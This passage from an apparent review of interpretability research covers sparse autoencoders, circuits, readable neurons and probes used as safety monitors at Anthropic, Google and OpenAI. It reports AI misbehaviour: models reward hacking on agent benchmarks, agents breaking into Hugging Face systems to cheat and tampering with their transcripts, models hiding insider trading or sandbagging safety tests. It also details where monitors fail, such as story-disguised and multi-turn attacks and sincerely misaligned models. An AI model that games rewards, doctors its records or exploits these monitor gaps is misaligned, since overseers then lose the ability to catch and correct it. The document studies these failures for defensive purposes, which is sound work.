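The second measure looks at the consequences of these errors. Researchers put the SAE's reconstruction into the running model and see how much its loss rises on ordinary text. They often report the result as

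loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_ablated − L_model)

where L_ablated is the loss after deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them nearly destroys the model, so the denominator is large and high scores are easy to get.

Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, July 2024) proposed a harsher comparison, based on how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as the original does with the SAE inserted. He estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

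An invented example shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with an SAE and to 12 when the activations are deleted. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. Suppose also that models of this kind follow the curve

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × c^(−0.15)

where c is training compute as a fraction of the original model's. A loss of 2.2 then corresponds to c = 0.03, so the same SAE that recovers 98% of the loss has thrown away the benefit of 97% of the compute.

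Bushnaq's figures are for the SAEs of 2024. Researchers have since reduced the added loss by 30% to 55% by lightly retraining the model around a fixed SAE, although the retrained model is no longer quite the one they set out to explain. EleutherAI, a research group, found that the strongest features, fewer than half of those active, can recover much of the loss in Gemma 2 9B. More radically, others have gone back to neurons, which need no reconstruction because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons contribute.

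Lindsey and colleagues provide the best-known figure for how often researchers can explain what a model does with its features, which the numbers above don't measure. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate the success rate on a random sample of Claude's work. Even a satisfying graph shows only part of what the model does on that prompt.

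### One task, many circuits

Explaining a large model one circuit at a time and adding up the results requires each task to have its own circuit. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on this, for opposite reasons.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to GPT-2 and the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They represented the model as a graph with an edge wherever one component's output can feed another, and searched for small sets of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. They call such a set a sheaf. This requirement is stricter than in most circuit research, which replaces the deleted parts with activations from altered prompts or with averages. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

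The first two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total, and both got every example right. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. They went on to find 20 good sheaves, and the number of edges common to all of them fell as they found more. They also found a sheaf with only three edges. When they forbade any one of those edges, the search still found another good sheaf, so none of the three was essential.

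Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives they found coexist in the intact model. GPT-2's backup heads don't account for these alternatives, because those heads mostly stay inactive until a researcher removes the main ones. Chen and colleagues expect to find similar alternatives in other large models, since the number of possible subgraphs grows very rapidly with a network's size.

The study also exposes a weakness in the common test of removing a circuit and checking that the model fails at the task. Without the first sheaf, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. But the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. The second sheaf may have needed the 96 missing edges, or the thousands of other edges may have interfered with it. Either way, the failure does not show that the first sheaf was the only way to do the task.

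The intact model may not use all these mechanisms. The search could switch more than 30,000 edges on or off, so it may have assembled some routes that GPT-2 never takes. Circuit searches return explanations even for random networks, which adds to this concern. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account among many, and that researchers should stop presenting it as *the* mechanism. They do not think their results make circuits meaningless.

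### One circuit, many tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether different tasks have different circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary and John" task, a multiple-choice question about colors mentioned in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an automated method scored every attention head and MLP block, and the top-scoring 10% became that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

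These circuits were consistent across prompts. A task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt with one scoring method and 78.4% with another. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the second, the difference was 5.4 points.

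Much of this comes from treating each MLP block as a single component. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found by the first method. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit containing a tenth of the components has about 23. If two circuits of that size consist entirely of MLP blocks, they must share at least 20, however different the tasks are.

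Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons. Removing a task's own neurons now did far more damage than removing another task's, so the circuits were specific to a task, but a task's circuit covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Preliminary results with learned features did not solve the problem.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. At the component level, two circuits for the same task found by different methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks found by one of those methods had an overlap of 0.56. These results make it hard to count each automatically selected circuit as an explained piece of a model. They don't refute the roles that Wang and colleagues carefully established for particular heads, because Li and Subramani tested automatically selected circuits.

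### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misjudged its most basic unit, the neuron. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was one of the OpenAI researchers whose early work on circuits helped establish the idea of superposition. He now thinks they misread the evidence and that most neurons have a function a person can understand.

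His main evidence from vision concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a notoriously confusing last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, but still didn't combine unrelated things.

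He explains many of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to respond to new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the difference doesn't measure progress on the same neurons. He also warns that the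 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) lists another of the essay's arguments, that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

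Research agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues checked these in three ways:

- Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the network repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
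- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. Most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, so even a rough description of a Colorado neuron would pass. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison. The second and third tests are more convincing because they check whether a description predicts something its author hasn't seen, though the second covers only strong activations.

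A 2.9% rise in loss also may not be small. On the invented scaling curve above, it would take the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, equivalent to losing about 70% of the training compute. The real figure for Qwen could be quite different, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the rise is small.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. With ten words per neuron, a complete description of what the largest model uses for one token would run to almost three million words. The original 92.2% also left out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included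 it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them instead of 7.8%.

Other work supports the narrower claim that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. Both answers include "John" (the program is John the Ripper), and the neuron makes that word more likely. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so explaining even a single fact involves many interpretable parts.

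Readable neurons can be useful even if they don't completely explain a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects could be used to steer models about as well as trained methods, and that they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Ninety per cent or a hundredth of a per cent

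Cammarata's essay drew strong reactions, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

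The 90% and the 0.01% do not conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how much of the model's workings anyone understands, including how the neurons combine. For example, labelling every neuron in the network that adds modulo 113 with its frequency would not explain how it computes its answers. Cammarata says that his findings are not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

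Hilton is right that readable neurons don't make the whole model readable, but his percentage is best taken as a rough expression of how little researchers know, since they have no agreed way to measure the total. Potts's word "hunch" is fair for an essay presented as a working hypothesis, but less fair to the later paper, whose descriptions passed tests they could have failed. The evidence so far supports his other objection.

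Transluce, a research organisation that has worked on neurons for longer, had a similar experience. It automatically generated descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these scored slightly better than human-written ones. Its researchers then moved on to circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. But Transluce found that the descriptions and circuits did not explain complex behaviour.

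The choice of test text matters too. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt. A neuron description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on these, and safety researchers care most about unusual inputs. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

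### Training models to be easier to explain

Researchers can train a model to have fewer connections to trace, rather than analyze one that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron ended up connected to only a few others. An SAE, by contrast, does not change the model's connections.

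Researchers tested small models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, an early neuron is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which makes the matching mark more likely. A person can check each step against the weights. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

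Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. No developer would use that much extra compute to train a frontier model. A more realistic use might be to train a sparse model as a readable stand-in for part of an ordinary one, and the paper includes early results for this. At frontier scale, an explanation of the stand-in would apply to the original only if the stand-in reproduced behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising a test, and changes to it predicted the effects of corresponding changes in the original. It would also help to know whether a second search of the sparse model finds the same circuit, since Chen and colleagues found many in GPT-2.

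### Leaving the explaining to agents

If an explanation of a large model has millions of parts, people can't write it by hand. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Their system, HYVE, starts with an already located circuit. It examines one component at a time, proposes what the component does, and writes code to test the proposal by changing activations. If the proposal fails the test, HYVE tries another.

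Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers, with 163 labelled components in total, trained to follow known programs so that the right answers would be known. One program tracks what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "x, a, x, x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. The agent has to work out both components' roles and the overall task.

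| Model running the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column slightly overstates the agents' ability, because there were only five types of role and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agents earned only about three fifths of the available marks on them. The stronger models usually started with sensible proposals. They more often went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty, or they never managed to confirm or reject a proposal.

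Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. The results are encouraging, but the agents may have read about such circuits during training. The circuits with known answers avoid this problem but have fewer than two components on average.

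Better coding models should reduce some of these failures. The harder problem is checking the results when nobody knows the answer, and more agents could just produce plausible mistakes faster. At frontier scale, agents would have to find the relevant parts of the model as well as describe them. They would also have to make predictions about new prompts and interventions before anyone ran the experiments. Those predictions would have to be more accurate than another agent's guesses from the prompt alone, and they would have to hold when several components change at once.

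## How well do probes work as safety monitors?

Developers began using probes on large models before they could explain how those models work. Google uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models, OpenAI uses them to monitor its own models as they work, and Anthropic has tested them on a month of Claude's live traffic. A monitor has to check every exchange, and nearly all exchanges are harmless, so its running cost and false alarms matter as much as the share of harmful exchanges it catches.

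### Why the probe goes first

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes monitors of this kind at Anthropic that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded. The second model has to process all the text from scratch, whereas a probe reuses activations that the guarded model already computes to answer.

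Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference for Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, and that model has the dimensions they assume, the total is

2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 20,000 times as many as a probe. But a probe works only on the model whose activations it was fitted to, so developers have to fit a new one for each new model, while they can use the same text-reading monitor for any of them.

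Even a free monitor would be of little use if it raised too many false alarms. Suppose that 100 in every million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe detects 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 99 harmful exchanges. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

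precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is this small, raising d from 99% to 100% barely changes precision, but cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 1% to 9%.

A developer who refused every flagged exchange would turn away 1% of ordinary requests. Developers usually avoid this by passing flagged exchanges to a slower, more expensive monitor. Suppose this second monitor detects 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

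| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Alarms that are real | Exchanges the second monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 0 |
| Second monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Probe, then second monitor | 94 | 100 | 48% | 10,098 |

The chain misses one more harmful exchange than the second monitor alone, but it does about a hundredth of the heavy computation and raises a hundredth of the false alarms. People could read the remaining 194 exchanges.

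The two monitors together perform this well only if they make their mistakes independently. A student's question about a famous break-in might well set off a false alarm in both. If the second monitor wrongly flags 20% of the harmless exchanges that the probe sends it, 2,000 false alarms remain and fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. The second monitor also can't catch anything the probe misses, because it reads only what the probe flags. Developers therefore usually set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at the first stage.

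### Anthropic's monitors for weapons questions

The simplest use for a probe is to detect misuse, such as a person asking for help with a biological weapon. An expert can usually tell from the request and the reply whether they are dangerous, so the labels and the error rates based on them are fairly trustworthy.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper replacement for Anthropic's text-reading monitors (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). They trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making bioweapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from people who had tried to get past earlier classifiers. They compared monitors using a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at higher rates is irrelevant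 to a monitor in use.

A probe that averaged over all the tokens did worse than the smallest text classifier in the comparison, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. A probe that used the peak of a running average instead did better than a text classifier using 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one using 9%. In the best low-compute method, which was not a probe, the researchers retrained the guarded model's last layer as a classifier and reused the rest of the model. This performed about as well as a text classifier using 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

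They then used the cheap monitors as the first stage of a chain, whose cost is

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Cunningham and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the model it guards. If the probe passes 5% of harmless prompts to a second monitor as large as the guarded model, the chain uses 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1% as much. In their tests, such chains reduced the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some chains did slightly better than the large monitor alone, apparently because the probe screened out many of the large monitor's false alarms and few of its correct detections. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the results may overstate how well the probes work, because nobody had written the test prompts to fool these particular probes.

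The 2026 system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also monitors Claude's replies as Claude writes them. This makes training harder because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. A conversation that ends with instructions for a weapon may start with ordinary chemistry, and standard training would push the probe to raise its score during the harmless part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

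They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed a harmful answer in about 1.4% of these exchanges. It did better than a very small text classifier and nearly as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that still takes far more compute to run than a probe. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

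Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of two text classifiers. It beat the pair of text classifiers because the probe's and the Haiku classifier's mistakes were closer to independent, as their scores on attempted attacks were less closely correlated than the two text classifiers' scores were. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

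In the final system, a probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and any exchange that scores above a threshold goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, about 55,000 of every million exchanges would go to the classifier and 500 would be marked for refusal. Some of those 500 may be justified, but if only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, at least 400 are mistakes.

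| System | Cost of monitoring, relative to the first row | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

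The system with the probe clearly needs much less extra compute than the original classifiers. Anthropic puts it at about 1% of the compute used to run the model, down from 23.7%. Whether the new system also refuses less often depends on the comparison. The original paper reported an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, but that was only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. In the newer measurements, the system with the probe refuses less often than the original classifiers and slightly more often than the two text-only systems that came between them.

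The evidence for better protection is weaker. In 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, people found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the old design's rate they would have found about four, so the new system is probably stronger, but one case is far too few to show that it beats the two intermediate systems.

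### Google's monitors for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are harder to monitor for, because a request to break into a system can look like a request to secure one. Kramár and colleagues had security experts label the prompts they used to train and test probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simpler probes failed on long inputs, which were also difficult for models that read the text. The probe they chose, which uses a short sliding window, missed 3.0% of attacks in long inputs. When prompted to act as monitors, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, and the small Flash Lite missed 55.4%.

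On the other test sets, neither the probe nor Flash was consistently better.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations of several turns flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
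| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe raised fewer false alarms on security professionals' legitimate requests and was better at detecting known jailbreaks. Flash was better at detecting harm that emerged gradually or was hidden in a story. The probe missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included attacks of that kind. The training data included nothing like the stories. The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which amounts to 7,000 false alarms per million.

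Kramár and colleagues set thresholds using a weighted average of error rates. On this measure, the probe had an error rate of 2.64%, worse than Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%) but better than Flash Lite (3.71%), at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text had an error rate of 6.18%.

How the tokens' scores were combined affected the error much more than the random starting point of training did. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points. Picking the best of these on validation data usually reduced the combined error by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best design had an error about 4 points lower than simply averaging the scores did. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, to try some 2,500 designs. This search independently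 produced the idea of using the highest score, and its final design did about as well as the researchers' own.

Their chain, unlike Anthropic's, lets the probe settle clear cases both ways. A very low score lets a prompt through, a very high score flags it, and only uncertain prompts go to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the chain made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. Another setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The chain may not be more accurate than Flash, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results. Similar accuracy at a fiftieth of the cost would still be reason enough to use it, and Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

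### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Misuse monitoring checks whether a user is trying to misuse the model, and the evidence is in the text of the conversation. A developer may also want to detect misbehavior by the model itself, such as hiding a mistake or working around a restriction. The text may not reveal this, and there are no confirmed examples of spontaneous deception to test probes on, so a low error rate is weaker evidence that a probe works here than it is for cyberattacks.

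OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a chain of monitors that the company runs on its internal traffic to detect misalignment. Activation probes form the first layer, "Layer 0", and check every token the model generates. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further stage of automated investigation, and people. The chain is meant to let staff step in before an incident gets worse.

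In such a chain, a probe's score only has to justify a closer look, not establish that the model meant to do harm. The later layers can then examine what the agent did. If it deleted a log file, for example, the missing file is a kind of evidence that activations can't provide. But this works only for intentions that lead to visible actions, and if the later layers receive only the cases the probes flag, the cases the probes miss go unexamined.

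OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents have good labels because someone has investigated them, but they include only cases that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks have known labels but may not resemble real misbehaviour. Audits can uncover cases that the monitors missed, but only if the auditors recognise them.

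### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task through a shortcut its developers didn't want, falls somewhere between misuse and hidden intent. A transcript may show an agent copying an answer key but not whether the agent understood this as cheating.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, reward hacked in between 50% and 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks for agents. The definition of reward hacking seems broad, since Goodfire's examples vary widely in severity and include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a memorised solution.

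Goodfire's researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means over simple, made-up code examples. To check what it represented, they looked for passages from the internet that scored highly along it. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information for itself in the image. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to track the general idea of gaming a measure.

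But both passages *describe* cheating, and an agent can think about cheating without doing it. It might notice a loophole and leave it alone, or review someone else's dishonest code. A good test of the probe would be whether it can distinguish these agents from ones that cheat.

According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning. That would be valuable, because agents can interfere with the written record. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But when a probe and a text monitor disagree, other evidence is needed to show which is right, such as a matching answer key. A second reading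 of the same transcript might not be enough.

False alarms are much less of a problem here than in misuse monitoring, because hacking is so common. If 500 of 1,000 attempts involve hacking, a probe with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 495 hacks and 5 honest attempts. That means 99% of its flags would be correct, although the same probe was almost useless on its own among a million chats. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs in which hacking is under way, and to find broken or impossible tasks, which encourage hacking. The second use doesn't require individual readings to be reliable, because a person can inspect any task on which nearly every attempt scores high.

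### Probes for deception

Researchers have tested probes for hidden intent on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to pursue a harmful goal. Researchers at Anthropic built a probe from pairs of exchanges such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. It predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe can't have memorised the trigger, because it was built without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But training a model to switch between two modes may make the switch unusually easy to detect, and a model that became deceptive in another way might have no such switch.

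*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that nobody had trained to deceive. The researchers fitted some probes using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and others using short role-playing scenes. They then tried the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

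Those numbers are close to the ones in the worked example. If 100 replies in a million were deceptive, this probe would catch almost all of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. For a cyberattack, a second monitor could read the flagged exchanges and dismiss most of them. It may find little evidence of deception, however, because a deceptive reply is meant to look honest. The 1% false alarm rate may also be too low, because it was measured on chat unrelated to deception. A model writing a crime novel or explaining how fraud works would be a harder test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the method promising but judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

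A probe that works in one setting may not work in another, as Bajwa and Poesio found when they moved their deception probes from simple facts to role-playing dialogues. A developer can't assume that a probe's published accuracy will hold for a new model doing different work.

A deception probe might also miss a dangerous model because the model isn't deceiving anyone. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes detect a conflict between a model's true goals and the ones it professes, and that a model that sincerely regards its harmful behaviour as right has no such conflict. Haralambiev trained two models with the same reinforcement-learning procedure, one to be openly hostile and the other to see its misbehaviour as virtuous, and found that probes could detect the first but not the second.

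Haralambiev also proves that no probe with a practical running time can do much better than guessing if the beliefs behind the misbehaviour are complex enough. The proof applies to models whose harmful behaviour depends on triggers that, as in cryptography, look random to anyone without the key. Nothing suggests that today's models are like that, so the experiment's result is the more immediate worry. However, a sincere model has less reason to disguise what it does, and a monitor that looks for harm might catch it when one that looks for lying would not.

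## Which agenda does better when both are tried on the same task?

A probe that detects most cyberattacks may still be the wrong choice if another tool would detect more, so researchers need to compare methods on the same model, with the same data and scoring. Several groups have now done this for three kinds of task: detecting a state, controlling it, and discovering something about a model without being told what to look for. In most of these comparisons, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent the explanation agenda, and linear probes or differences of means represent the measurement agenda.

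### Detecting harmful intent

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to make better detectors. An ordinary linear probe can rely on any quirk that happens to separate the training examples, and it will then make errors on other data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features has fewer such quirks to rely on. If those features represent concepts the model uses, such as danger or violence, the probe should also work on new kinds of prompts.

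Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in March 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. A second test set of 3,850 prompts drew on other datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

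The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fully separate even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features did separate them fully, and it also did well on held-out familiar prompts. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

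Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly. Another possibility they raise is that the SAE's dictionary contains features for misleading cues, which a sparse probe can select as easily as features for harmful intent. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

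The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups was one that responded to question marks. The researchers corrected this before running the final comparison. Without the SAE, they might never have noticed the problem, and the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false cue.

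### The same contest on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could just be a bad task for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five other methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

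Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two sets of methods, one with SAE probes and one without. For each task, they chose the method from each set that did best on validation data, and only then looked at the test data. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe from the first set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and that set's average test result was slightly worse than the other's.

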